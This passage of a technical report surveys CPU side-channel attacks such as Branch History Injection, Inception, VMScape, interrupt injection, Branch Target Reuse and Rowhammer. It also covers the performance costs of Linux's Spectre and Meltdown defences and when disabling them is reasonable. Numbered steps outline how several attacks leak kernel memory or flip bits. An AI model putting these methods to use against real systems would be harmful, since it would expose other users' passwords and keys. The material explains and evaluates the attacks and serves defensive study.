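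Manufacturers also have to be willing to look for these flaws. In the conference talk *the microarchitectures that I saw and the ones that I hope to one day see*, the Intel engineer who handled Horn's report recalls proposing a programme in early 2017 to look for side channels in Intel's processors. Management agreed by March, but reversed the decision after a senior security expert said the programme would bring no return on investment. Horn's report arrived in June. This is one person's account, and a search begun that spring might not have found Spectre before Horn did.

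### Holding secrets back

Several academic designs would deal with the common cause instead of one buffer at a time. Yu, Yan and colleagues proposed one of the best known, speculative taint tracking, in 2019. It lets transient instructions read secrets and calculate with them, but stops them from leaving a trace that depends on the secret. In the two-line example of variant 1, it works as follows:

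1. The processor predicts that the bounds check will succeed and reads array1[x]. It marks the result as tainted, because the read may turn out to be wrong.
2. It multiplies the value by 4,096. The product is tainted too, since it comes from a tainted value.
3. The next instruction would use the product as an address in array2. That read would change the cache in a way that depends on the secret, so the processor holds it back.
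4. If the check succeeds, the processor removes the taint and the read goes ahead. If it fails, the processor discards everything and the cache contains no trace.

Most instructions don't use a tainted value as an address, so they run at full speed. In simulations with standard test programs, the design slowed the processor by 8.5% when it guarded only against wrong branch predictions, and by 14.5% when it covered every reason a read might be cancelled, including the exceptions that Meltdown uses.

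Like speculative load hardening, the protection does not cover secrets that were already in a register. It also taints only values that come from memory, so as described it would not stop divider sampling, where the secret comes from an arithmetic circuit. Designers would have to identify every place old data can come from, and the leaks found since 2019 suggest that they don't have a complete list.

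No mainstream processor includes the design. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* concluded in 2023 that the products on sale still left the root cause of Spectre unresolved. Manufacturers have probably avoided the design for commercial reasons. It would slow every program, including the many that handle no secrets, and a manufacturer that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors in benchmarks. The tracking would also add work to the circuits that decide which instruction runs next. A small delay there can lower the clock speed of the whole chip, and the simulations did not measure that loss. Manufacturers can often fix a newly discovered leak with microcode instead, and only the customers who need that fix have to accept the slowdown.

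## Later bypasses of the branch-prediction defences

Manufacturers have kept indirect branch prediction and used measures such as retpolines, eIBRS and IBPB to try to stop attackers from steering it. Researchers have since bypassed all three, and each attack exposed an assumption behind the existing defences.

| Made public | Attack | Chips | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Intel with eIBRS, some Arm | Labelling predictions by privilege level stops programs from influencing the kernel's branches |
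| 2022 | Attack on AMD's LFENCE defence | AMD | A barrier before a jump leaves no time for a leak |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Intel Skylake family, AMD | Attackers can't steer function returns |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Only real branches affect the predictor |
| 2024 | Native Branch History Injection | Intel | Attackers must load their own code into the kernel |
| May 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel | Every prediction gets the right privilege label |
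| May 2025 | Training Solo | Intel | Attackers can't make the kernel train its own predictor |
| September 2025 | VMScape | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, Intel Coffee Lake | Protecting the host's kernel protects the host |
| August 2026 | Interrupt injection | AMD Zen 2, partly Intel | Nothing harmful runs between cleaning the predictor and using it |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Intel, AMD, Arm | Old predictions disappear when new code replaces old code |

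### Branch history and AMD's barrier

A processor with eIBRS doesn't use a user program's predictions for the kernel's indirect branches. But it uses the branch history buffer to choose among the kernel's own predictions, and that buffer still holds the program's recent branches when the program calls the kernel. In Branch History Injection, the attacker runs a chosen series of branches just before the call, so that the kernel's next indirect branch matches a prediction the kernel created for a different branch. The processor uses that prediction because it is correctly labelled as the kernel's.

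This method can send the kernel only to places it jumps to in normal operation, and one of those places must contain a gadget. Developers thought these limits made the attack infeasible unless users could load their own code through eBPF, so the main fix was to stop ordinary users from loading it.

AMD had recommended putting an lfence barrier before each indirect jump as a simpler alternative to the retpoline. The barrier made the processor wait for the real destination before running the jump, which was supposed to leave too little time for a wrong prediction to leak anything. Trujillo and Yan recount in *TONTOU* that other researchers showed that this was insufficient, and AMD adopted ordinary retpolines.

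### Attacks on returns

Retbleed undermined that choice in the same year. Retpolines replace indirect jumps with returns, and Retbleed let an attacker control where the processor predicted those returns would go. On Intel's Skylake family, it exploited the empty return stack buffer, a weakness that Linux developers had knowingly left open in 2018. On AMD's chips, the attack worked even when the buffer wasn't empty, because a return could share an entry in the branch target buffer with a jump that the attacker had trained. The processor then predicted that the return would go to the attacker's chosen destination.

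Besides using IBRS on Skylake, Linux gained call-depth tracking, which resembles the call counting that Molnar proposed in 2018. On AMD processors, the kernel replaced each of its returns with a jump to one shared return instruction, so it had to clean the predictor entry for only that address whenever a program entered the kernel.

Inception bypassed the shared return about a year later. A processor predicts branches before it has decoded the instructions, so it can predict a branch where the code has none. The attacker trains the predictor to treat an ordinary kernel instruction as a call. The processor then adds a return address to the return stack buffer before it detects that there was no call. By repeating this, the attacker fills several entries with a chosen address, and later returns transiently jump to it.

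In a thesis on the attack, Trujillo reports a leak of 39 bytes a second with 93.5% accuracy on Zen 4, AMD's newest design at the time. The attack found the hash (the scrambled form) of the administrator's password in six of ten attempts, in a median of 40 minutes. Trujillo proposed emptying the branch target buffer at every switch between a program and the kernel. AMD chose a lighter repair called Safe RET. Just before each return in the kernel, a call instruction puts a harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer, which the processor then uses as its prediction.

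### Attacks using the kernel's own code

In 2024, researchers showed that Branch History Injection did not need eBPF, because Linux already contained usable gadgets at ordinary jump destinations. Trujillo and Yan cite one at the start of a function in Linux 6.6. On older Intel processors, a loop now overwrites the branch history at each kernel entry. Newer ones have a control called BHI_DIS_S that isolates the kernel's history in hardware, and on the latest chips this protection is always on. In June 2024, *Indirector* (Coopersmith, 2024) relayed the announcement of another variant 2 attack, which targeted the indirect branch predictor in Intel's Alder Lake and Raptor Lake chips.

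Two attacks from May 2025 showed that separating programs from the kernel was harder than the designers of eIBRS had assumed, and that separation alone was not enough. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi studied when the predictor receives its updates. The processor sends the outcome of a branch and the current privilege level to the predictor separately, with some delay. If a program enters the kernel before an update arrives, the predictor can store the program's training as if it came from the kernel, so even an operating system that enables eIBRS correctly is exposed.

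In Training Solo, the attacker calls the kernel in ways that make one kernel branch train another, instead of training the kernel's predictor directly. The attack would therefore work even if the labels were always right. Some versions use classic BPF (cBPF), an older, more limited relative of eBPF that ordinary programs can still use, for example to restrict their own system calls. In response, Intel advised clearing the branch history after such code runs, and introduced an instruction that stops earlier history from affecting later predictions. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) presented more attacks across privilege boundaries, with all the Spectre defences switched on, though its demonstration relied on eBPF.

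VMScape, from September 2025, exploited a gap in the defences between a guest virtual machine and the software that runs it. Part of that software runs on the host as an ordinary user program, often QEMU. On AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake processors, a guest could steer indirect branches in that program. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) quotes a leak rate of 32 bytes a second from an unmodified QEMU on Zen 4. According to SecurityWeek, finding and copying a disk encryption key took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

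The researchers showed that the host could prevent the VMScape attack by flushing the predictor at selected moments. According to Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025), existing controls can stop the attack once Linux applies them to the affected software. News of the fault spread slowly. In mid-November, Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, replied to a reader who wondered why nobody had mentioned it on a leading security mailing list.

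### Interrupt injection

Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT noticed that most of these repairs clean or isolate some of the predictor's state, either once at kernel entry or just before each protected branch, and that the processor uses that state a little later. The name TONTOU, short for "time of neutralization to time of use", refers to this gap. An attacker who can make the kernel run other code during the gap can contaminate the predictor again.

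Interrupts provide such code. A processor can pause the kernel at almost any instruction to handle a timer, a key press or a network packet. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers to the nanosecond. Against Safe RET on Zen 2, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker trains the predictor so that the kernel's interrupt handler will set off Inception.
2. The attacker sets a timer and calls the kernel.
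3. At the end of a kernel function, Safe RET puts its harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer.
4. The timer goes off before the return runs. The processor switches to the interrupt handler, and Inception fills the buffer with the attacker's address.
5. The handler finishes and the kernel resumes where it left off. The return transiently goes to the attacker's gadget.

The gap in step 4 is two instructions and six bytes long. The researchers made it last longer by using the core's other thread to push those bytes out of the first-level and second-level caches, so the processor had to wait for them. Between 5% and 12% of the interrupts then arrived in the gap. The attacker must also control two registers, which happened about 2% of the time with the best system call the researchers found.

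On a machine running Linux 6.14 with its default defences, the attack used eight cores in parallel to read 5.47 bytes a second with 91.97% accuracy. It first had to locate the kernel in memory, which it did in all ten attempts, taking a median of 548 seconds.

Copying the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory at 5.47 bytes a second would take about a century, so the researchers looked only for the file of password hashes. They started a login program, which made the system load the file at the start of a memory page, and tested which pages began with "root", the name of the administrator's account. To shorten the search, they had filled more than 10 gigabytes with their own marked pages, which they could skip. The search took 18 minutes on average and found the file in five of ten attempts.

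The results on other chips were weaker. Interrupts caused wrong predictions in 0.22% of trials on Intel's Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Cascade Lake Refresh, but the researchers had added the vulnerable code to the kernel themselves and did not show a complete leak. Zen 4 produced no wrong predictions because Inception did not change the top entry of its return stack buffer. Intel's Raptor Lake, which has the same BHI_DIS_S control as Arrow Lake, also produced none. Trujillo and Yan suspect Intel implemented this control differently in the two generations.

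### The replies to interrupt injection

The researchers told AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026. Two AMD engineers wrote a Linux fix dated 2 June, and public disclosure followed on 6 August. With this fix, if an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the kernel finishes the sequence itself and avoids running the exposed return. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. The gap is in Linux's implementation, but Linux needs Safe RET only because of a weakness in AMD's processors. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the bulletin named no patch or kernel version, so administrators had no easy way to check whether they had the fix.

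Intel paid the researchers a bonus but planned no new measures. It told The Hacker News that its existing guidance covered the behaviour, but the publication found no mention of interrupts in that guidance. A better argument for Intel's position is that nobody has demonstrated a leak on its chips, where an attacker would also need a suitable gadget already in the kernel. Trujillo and Yan think a complete attack is possible because earlier work found such gadgets. Arm replied that the method would not give an attacker direct control over where a branch goes.

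Older Intel chips would also be difficult to fix. Clearing the branch history after each interrupt would leave the same history every time, making it easier for an attacker's training to match the victim's branch.

### Branch Target Reuse

Many programs generate processor instructions while they run, a technique called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. Browsers do this with JavaScript, and Linux does it with BPF programs. When they no longer need a piece of code, they reuse its memory for another. The processor makes sure that it doesn't officially run the old instructions, but it may keep the old branch predictions. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by a research group in Amsterdam, turns these leftovers into an attack:

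1. The attacker gets the compiler to produce a piece of code and runs it, so the predictor records where it starts.
2. The attacker has that code removed and new code placed over part of the same memory.
3. The attacker triggers the same indirect branch again. The processor transiently jumps to the old starting point, which is now somewhere inside the new code.

The jump can skip a safety check at the start of the new code or land in the middle of an instruction, where the processor interprets the remaining bytes as different instructions. In the attack on Linux, the new code is a harmless cBPF program whose constants form a gadget when read from the wrong position. Linux has an optional setting that disguises such constants, but the researchers got around it by hiding the gadget in jump distances.

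The attack read 8 bytes a second on a recent Intel processor. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that this was enough to obtain the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings. Five minutes at that speed yields only 2,400 bytes, which is enough because the attack follows the kernel's list of processes to its target, as the Meltdown researchers did with VeraCrypt.

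VUSec also tested two other JIT compilers. In Firefox, stale predictions lasted long enough on Intel chips to allow an estimated leak of tens of bytes a second, but the researchers did not build a complete attack. GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, masks memory accesses to protect against Spectre. A stale prediction could jump past the mask, but the system's other work erased the predictions before the researchers could use them. The researchers expect that better timing might overcome this.

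The hardware manufacturers replied that software should use the existing IBPB. Linux now issues an IBPB on all cores when a cBPF program reuses memory from earlier BPF code, and tries to avoid such reuse. Oracle randomised where GraalVM places its code, and Mozilla is relying mainly on site isolation.

The Linux fix arrived in early July. In *Backports available*, Gupta (2026) announced versions for older kernels on 29 July, two months before VUSec published the attack. The process was more orderly than in January 2018.

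grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* describes an attack that still worked on Intel processors after an IBPB, until Intel fixed the fault with a microcode update. Most user programs, including ones that handle passwords, don't request the barrier. Chrome was the only exception known to grsecurity.

### RISC-V inherits the problem

RISC-V manufacturers could have learned from this history before they sold their first out-of-order chips. But when the CISPA and KU Leuven researchers tested every such processor on the market, all were vulnerable. Their paper, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), reports the first attack to read arbitrary kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware. Compilers, applications and the Linux kernel largely lacked defences for these chips because many people had considered them too simple to be vulnerable.

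RISC-V has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, equivalent to lfence on Intel and AMD processors, so the researchers had to find by experiment which existing instructions stop it. Their results may not apply to other chips, since *ProcReverser* (2026) notes that the conditions for an attack and the strength of a defence vary between RISC-V designs. The researchers also searched Linux for gadgets and contributed patches, and its developers have accepted several. SC Media reports that SiFive and T-Head are working on the findings.

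### Have criminals used these attacks?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of criminals using any of the attacks in this section. In a statement about interrupt injection, Intel told The Hacker News that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The Hacker News also reported a similar finding by Cloudflare, covering three years of its Workers service. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, as it is for the years before 2018, but eight years without a confirmed case suggests that large-scale criminal use is unlikely.

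One reason may be that the attacker must already be running code on the victim's machine. AMD's bulletin describes such an attacker, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) gives the Linux fault behind Branch Target Reuse a medium severity of 5.5 out of 10. On a personal computer, someone who can install a program usually has easier ways to steal data. Kaspersky makes a similar criticism of some earlier research on virtual machines, which assumed the attacker had already placed malware on the host. VMScape doesn't require malware on the host, since a cloud customer can start the attack from a rented virtual machine.

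The attacks are too slow to copy a whole computer's memory, but passwords and encryption keys are short, and the 2025 and 2026 attacks reached their targets within minutes. A commenter on Red Hat's *Bug 2507218 (CVE-2026-64507)* (2026) argued that Branch Target Reuse was therefore a practical risk, particularly now that VUSec had published working code. However, the demonstrations took place under favourable conditions, and the interrupt attack failed to find the password file in half its attempts. An attacker who gets a password hash still has to guess the password.

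The danger is therefore greatest for shared servers. For most home users, malicious software that needs no processor fault is a bigger risk.

### Are the attacks running out?

Some recent developments suggest that the defences are becoming harder to bypass. Newer AMD processors don't predict indirect jumps and calls in the kernel, so an attacker has no such predictions to manipulate there. Interrupt injection also needed much more preparation than the original variant 2, because the attacker had to combine an older attack with a precisely timed interrupt and a second thread that slowed the victim down.

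On Zen 2, Linux developers have changed how the kernel returns from functions three times in four years, after Retbleed, Inception and interrupt injection. Interrupt injection revived an attack that Safe RET had stopped. VMScape affected newer chips too, including Zen 5, AMD's latest generation at the time.

*SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many bypasses to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and optimistic or unclear assumptions about attackers. Developers can fix the mistakes one by one until few remain, but faulty assumptions are harder to eliminate because they concern processor behaviour that manufacturers don't fully document and can change in the next generation. Trujillo and Yan could not predict Arrow Lake's behaviour from Raptor Lake's, even though both have a control with the same name.

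On this evidence, variant 2 is still an open-ended class of attack, although individual routes into the kernel are closing. Switching off a prediction closes a route more reliably than cleaning the predictor, because cleaning leaves a gap before the predictor is next used. *SpecIBT* proposes a defence with a formal proof that it works. Such a proof covers only the behaviour included in its model of the processor, so a proof based on a model without interrupts could not have ruled out the MIT attack.

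## What the defences cost in speed, and who switched them off

The defences against Spectre and Meltdown make a processor do extra work or stop it from using some of its predictions. Early estimates of the slowdown varied widely. The Register's *Meltdown, Spectre bug patch slowdown gets real* (2018) put it at roughly 5 to 30%, and repeated an estimate that the lost computing was worth $6 billion a year. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* found that, on the computers the company monitors for its customers, the extra time processors spent in the kernel averaged less than 1% of total capacity. Both can be right, because the slowdown depends on what a program does.

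### Where the extra work falls

Most of the defences add work at one of three moments:

- **Entering or leaving the kernel.** With KPTI, the processor switches page tables each way. On chips with the 2019 buffer leaks, it also clears those buffers before it returns to the program.
- **Indirect branches.** A retpoline replaces a predicted jump with one that the processor always predicts wrongly.
- **Switching between programs.** The kernel flushes the branch predictor with IBPB and refills the return stack buffer.

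A program that calculates for minutes without doing any of these things runs at almost full speed. But a few defences act all the time, such as the masks that browsers add to JavaScript.

Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, timed the individual steps on eight processors. The table gives the results for six of them, in clock cycles.

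| Processor | One page-table switch | Clearing the buffers | One IBPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Broadwell (2014) | 206 | 610 | 5,573 |
| Intel Skylake (2015) | 191 | 518 | 4,537 |
| Intel Cascade Lake (2019) | Not needed | 458 | 340 |
| Intel Ice Lake server (2021) | Not needed | Not needed | 836 |
| AMD Zen (2017) | Not needed | Not needed | 7,370 |
| AMD Zen 3 (2020) | Not needed | Not needed | 808 |

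These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of a core's time that any program loses. That share is the extra cycles per system call (a request to the kernel) times the calls per second, divided by the core's cycles per second.

On the Broadwell chip, each call needs two page-table switches and one buffer clear, which together add 1,022 cycles. The chip runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, so a light program that makes 10,000 calls a second loses about 10 million cycles a second, or 0.4% of the core's time. A heavy program that makes 200,000 calls a second loses 204 million, or 8.5%. On the Ice Lake server chip, neither program loses any time to these two defences.

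The two page-table switches account for an estimated 0.9% overhead on the Broadwell chip. This estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as address translations that the processor has to look up again after a switch. The Netflix engineer Brendan Gregg estimated that KPTI alone added about 2% overhead at 50,000 calls a second, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). Gregg used other processors, which may explain part of the gap.

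### KPTI, from 0.28% to over 800%

Gruss and colleagues, who invented KPTI, published the lowest figure for its slowdown, an average of 0.28%. They ran three sets of test programs on one Skylake desktop computer and found average slowdowns of 0.37%, 0.39% and 0.09%, with a worst single result of 0.68%. Two of the three sets, PARSEC and SPLASH-2x, consist mostly of long calculations. Behrens later ran three PARSEC programs with all of Linux's default defences switched on, and the running time usually changed by less than 0.5%. The 0.28% figure was therefore probably accurate for the programs tested, but a poor guide to programs that call the kernel constantly.

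Hansen disputed that figure when he posted the revised patches. He considered a 5% slowdown typical, and the worst he had seen was about 30%, in a networking test. He also timed a very short system call, lseek, which changes the current position in a file. One thread could make 5.2 million such calls a second without the patches, 3.0 million with them, and 2.2 million with the patches but without PCIDs, the labels that let the processor avoid emptying the TLB. With PCIDs, the patches therefore added about 141 nanoseconds to each call. On a processor running at three billion cycles a second, that would be about 420 cycles, close to what Behrens measured for two page-table switches.

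Gregg (2018), in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, separately varied how often a program called the kernel and how much memory it used between calls. Memory use matters because a program that uses more memory depends on more stored address translations. With 5,000 calls a second on each processor and 100 megabytes of memory in regular use, KPTI slowed the test by 2.1% without PCIDs and by 0.5% with them.

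Gregg then switched to huge pages, which cover more memory with each translation, and the test ran 3.0% faster than it had before KPTI. The gain came from the huge pages, which an owner could also have used without KPTI.

At the other extreme, a test that did almost nothing except call the kernel slowed by over 800% without PCIDs. The processor spent half its cycles looking up address translations, and completed 0.10 instructions per cycle instead of 0.86. Few real programs behave like this. Many Netflix services made fewer than 10,000 kernel calls a second on each processor, and Gregg expected the company's cloud systems to slow by between 0.1% and 6%, or by less than 2% after tuning.

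Gregg also checked these estimates against larger programs. For a MySQL database test with 75,000 calls a second on each processor, he predicted a loss of about 4% from his graphs and measured 5% on one system and 3% on another. The estimate was less accurate for an application under a stress test, where he predicted a loss of less than 12% and measured 25%. Gregg guessed that this application depended more heavily on stored translations than his simple test did.

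How a database stores its tables can affect how much KPTI slows it down. MariaDB Foundation's *MyISAM and KPTI* warns of a heavy slowdown when MariaDB scans tables stored with its MyISAM engine. With its Aria engine, the largest test took 6.34 seconds without KPTI and 6.30 seconds with it.

### Slower kernel operations

In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) tested 36 versions of Linux on one Intel server, using their own set of small tests, LEBench. Each test times a single kernel operation, such as reading a file or creating a process. KPTI slowed these operations by 22% on average, and it slowed the worst affected, receiving a network message, by 63%.

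PCIDs usually reduced the slowdown, for example from 113% to 47% for the shortest file read. But they increased it from 18% to 53% in one test that released a few pages of memory, because the processor takes longer to remove a single translation when it carries a PCID label.

Retpolines had a more uneven effect, since the slowdown depends on the number of indirect branches. The system call select, which programs use to check whether any of their network connections are ready, made 31 indirect calls in the test. Each one took an extra 30 to 35 cycles, adding about 1,000 cycles and slowing the test by 68%. A similar call, poll, slowed by 89%.

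Nearly all the indirect calls in select came from three places in the code, and most led to the same few destinations. Ren and colleagues changed the kernel to check for those destinations first and call them directly, as Turner had suggested for retpolines in general. This cut the slowdown of select to 5.7% without weakening the protection.

Ren and colleagues made the Redis database up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache up to 33% and Nginx up to 34% faster, by undoing 11 changes to Linux. Only two of the 11 were defences against Spectre and Meltdown, so these figures don't show how much those defences alone slowed the programs. Another was a debugging feature left on by mistake in some Ubuntu versions. It slowed the tests by 50% on average, more than twice as much as KPTI, and Ubuntu took 11 months to fix the error.

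### Old chips and new ones

Hardware fixes have removed most of this slowdown from newer computers. Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022) compared eight processors in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, work that also forms part of Behrens's thesis. They ran each test with Linux's default defences, then turned these off one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the slowdown.

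| Type of work | Slowdown from default defences |
|---|---|
| Kernel operations (LEBench), older Intel chips | Over 30% |
| Kernel operations (LEBench), newest Intel chips | Under 3% |
| JavaScript in Firefox (Octane 2), all chips | 15 to 25% |
| Kernel operations inside a virtual machine, from the host's defences | Within 3%, too small to separate from noise |
| Long calculations (PARSEC) | Usually within 0.5% |

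Results on the kernel tests improved mainly because new chips no longer need the slowest defences. The remaining defences did not all become faster. A retpoline adds 49 cycles to an indirect branch on Cascade Lake, compared with 28 on the older Broadwell. But Cascade Lake has eIBRS, which adds no measurable time to the branch, so Linux uses eIBRS there instead of retpolines.

Virtual machines lost little speed because they rarely hand control to the host. In one test they did so tens of thousands of times a second, while the LEBench benchmark made millions of system calls.

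The JavaScript slowdown did not shrink, because no manufacturer has fixed variant 1 in hardware. Masking array indexes slowed the browser test by about 4%, and similar protection for object types slowed it by about 6%. Much of the remaining slowdown came from the processor setting that blocks Spectre-STL. The browser result is the most relevant for home users, who spend more time on web pages than on programs resembling LEBench.

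One defence even made some programs faster. Linux used to postpone saving a program's floating-point registers until another program needed them, and in 2018 researchers found that the old contents could leak. Linux now saves the registers every time it switches programs. On modern processors, this often takes less time than handling the exception that the old method relied on.

Behrens concluded in January 2022 that the attacks whose defences still slowed new chips all dated from 2018, and that those found later had been fixed in hardware or could be blocked with little loss of speed. He added that this pattern might not continue.

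### Retbleed and later repairs

Retbleed appeared six months later and forced Linux to use IBRS on Skylake after all. *RETBLEED* (Wikner and Razavi, 2022) reports that the attack read kernel memory at 219 bytes a second on Intel's Coffee Lake and 3.9 kilobytes a second on AMD's Zen 2, rates that developers could hardly ignore.

IBRS is slow on these older chips partly because the processor stops predicting indirect branches altogether while the setting is on, as Behrens found. According to Phoronix's *Retbleed*, kernel developers called IBRS a "performance horror show" and looked for an alternative. They settled on call-depth tracking, which refills the return stack buffer before it runs out. In their benchmarks it was faster than IBRS, though how much faster depended on the chip and the program.

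One of Retbleed's discoverers attacked the new method and could no longer extract a usable signal, but the developers admitted that they had no scientific proof it would hold up against future research. Owners of Skylake computers could choose between this method and a slower defence with stronger evidence behind it.

On AMD's chips, the strongest defence against Retbleed flushes the predictor with IBPB. Phoronix's *Following Retbleed, The Combined CPU Security Mitigation Impact For AMD Zen 2* treats it as opt-in. Few owners would want to use it often, because an IBPB takes 1,088 cycles on Zen 2, several times as long as switching page tables on an old Intel chip.

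The repair for Downfall restricts the gather instruction, so it can slow a calculation that uses gather even if it never calls the kernel. It doesn't slow programs that don't use gather. The PARSEC results from 2022 therefore can't show that every long calculation still runs at full speed. The figure of under 3% for new Intel chips is also out of date, because it predates the defences against Branch History Injection, Branch Privilege Injection and Training Solo, which add work on some of those chips.

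### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement over the slowdown comes from the choice of program to test. In a test by Ren and colleagues, the data-processing system Spark spent 3% of its time in the kernel and Redis spent 41%. If every kernel operation took 22% longer, Spark would slow by less than 1% and Redis by about 9%.

Studies also measure different sets of defences. Gregg listed four possible sources of slowdown for a cloud customer: KPTI in the customer's kernel, Intel's microcode, changes to the provider's host software, and retpolines. His tests covered only the first. A test that Canella and colleagues cite compared Linux 4.19 with all its default defences to the same kernel without them. The defences slowed Intel computers by 7 to 16% and AMD computers by 3 to 4%.

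Small slowdowns are hard to measure. At first, Behrens's results varied from run to run by about as much as the effects he was looking for, so he repeated each test until the average was precise enough. A single benchmark that shows a 2% difference is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the two runs used different kernel versions.

### Defences that Linux leaves off

Linux does not switch on every known defence. Its developers refused IBRS on Skylake in 2018 partly because it was slow. They also leave hyper-threading on by default on processors affected by the 2019 buffer leaks, although two threads on one core can still leak data to each other. Behrens writes that developers considered the risk acceptable given the speed lost by turning hyper-threading off.

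STIBP stops one thread on a processor core from controlling the other's indirect branch predictions. Linux developers turned it on for all programs in 2018, then reversed that default because many programs slowed down.

The setting that blocks Spectre-STL slowed one of the PARSEC programs by as much as 34%, and the slowdown was larger on newer chips. Linux therefore applied it only to programs that requested it or that used seccomp, which lets a program restrict its own system calls. Firefox uses seccomp, so it received the protection automatically. From version 5.16, released in January 2022, Linux stopped applying the setting to seccomp programs by default. This removed part of the browser slowdown that Behrens measured, but it also left seccomp programs without the protection unless they request it.

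More complete protection would be slower still. *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) reports an overhead of 3 to 10 times for a more thoroughly protected kernel, both on a general system benchmark and programs that read and write a lot of data. Phoronix's *The Brutal Performance Impact From Mitigating The LVI Vulnerability* calls a barrier after every load "quite crippling", but says most people should not need one. These figures make the developers' refusals easier to understand, though the remaining attacks are still possible.

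Some engineers want to avoid the choice by redesigning the kernel. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a talk listed by the Linux Plumbers Conference, judged flushing buffers too slow a way to protect virtual machines completely, and argued for address space isolation (ASI). Behrens's experimental kernel, WARD, uses a related idea. When a program makes a system call, WARD maps only that program's data if that is enough to handle the call. Other programs' data then cannot leak, so the kernel can skip many defences. WARD removed up to half of the slowdown on older processors.

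*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* argues that the oldest defences remain the most popular even though newer proposals are faster and more thorough. It calls the older defences' performance penalties "prohibitive", which is more accurate for Skylake than for Ice Lake. Most owners of recent chips would gain little speed by replacing them.

### Turning the defences off

Linux users can disable almost all the processor defences at once by starting the kernel with the option mitigations=off. Larabel (2022), in *Retbleed Impact, Overall CPU Security Mitigation Cost For Intel Xeon E3 v5*, used this option to measure how much the defences together slowed a Skylake computer. The option does not affect defences built into applications, such as the masks in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which have their own settings.

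Turning off the defences is reasonable on a computer that runs only code its owner trusts, such as a research machine used only by one team for its calculations. But the defences barely slow long calculations, so the team would gain very little. A busy database on an old Intel server would gain more, but turning them off there is reasonable only if the server doesn't share its physical processor with strangers and the owner is confident that nobody can run code on it through another security hole.

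Turning the defences off on a shared machine puts other people's data at risk. A cloud host, a university login server and a computer that runs customers' scripts all have users who do not trust one another. The risk is less clear on a desktop computer, which may have one user but still runs code from every website that user visits. A browser's site isolation relies on the kernel and processor to keep those sites' processes apart.

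In 2025, Linux added attack-vector controls, which let administrators choose a level of protection between full and none. They specify which boundaries matter, such as the one between programs and the kernel or between a virtual machine and its host, and Linux picks the defences for each. Someone who runs trusted programs on a computer without virtual machines no longer has to know the names of dozens of attacks to choose defences, but still has to judge correctly which programs to trust.

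Also in 2025, Ubuntu removed Spectre protections from Intel's graphics compute software, which lets programs use the graphics processor for general calculations. Ubuntu relied on the kernel's protections instead, so the change was much narrower than mitigations=off. However, a user who disables the kernel's defences can no longer count on a second layer in the graphics software.

There are no reliable public figures for how many people turn the defences off. Linux does not report its startup options centrally, and the popularity of online advice about mitigations=off indicates interest in the option but not how many people use it. Many owners also have weaker protection without choosing it, because the defaults leave hyper-threading on and the Spectre-STL setting off.

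## Other chip faults found late, 2014 to 2026

Serious chip faults unrelated to speculative execution have also stayed hidden for years. Since 2014, researchers have found them in memory chips, in the most privileged mode of AMD's processors and in the check that protects those processors from forged microcode. Data centre operators have found individual processors that calculate wrongly without warning, and Intel has sold desktop processors that wore out early.

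### Rowhammer

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and to read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that opening and closing one row many times makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An ordinary program can cause this without writing any data:

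1. It reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank, a group of rows of which only one can be open at a time.
2. It flushes both addresses from the cache, so the next reads must go to memory again.
3. It repeats this millions of times, and each read closes one row and opens the other.

When the program read only one address, the row stayed open and no bits flipped. When it read two addresses, it flipped 22,871 bits in a two-gigabyte module on a computer with an Intel Haswell processor. It flipped only 59 on an AMD computer that accessed memory about half as fast.

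A memory row can open once every 55 nanoseconds, or about 1.16 million times between refreshes, and opening it 139,000 times was enough to flip a bit. The researchers found errors in 110 of 129 modules, from all three major manufacturers. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every tested module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb one another, and they screened for the resulting errors. But Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) estimate in *RowHammer* that finding them all could take days or weeks of testing. Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" by 2012, so part of the industry knew about the problem before the public did. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that a conference rejected the researchers' first paper on it in 2013.

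Neighbouring rows can belong to different programs, so Rowhammer also breaks the separation between programs. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used it to attack the kernel by flipping bits in page table entries. A flipped bit can redirect an entry to one of the attacker's own page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table and reach all of physical memory.

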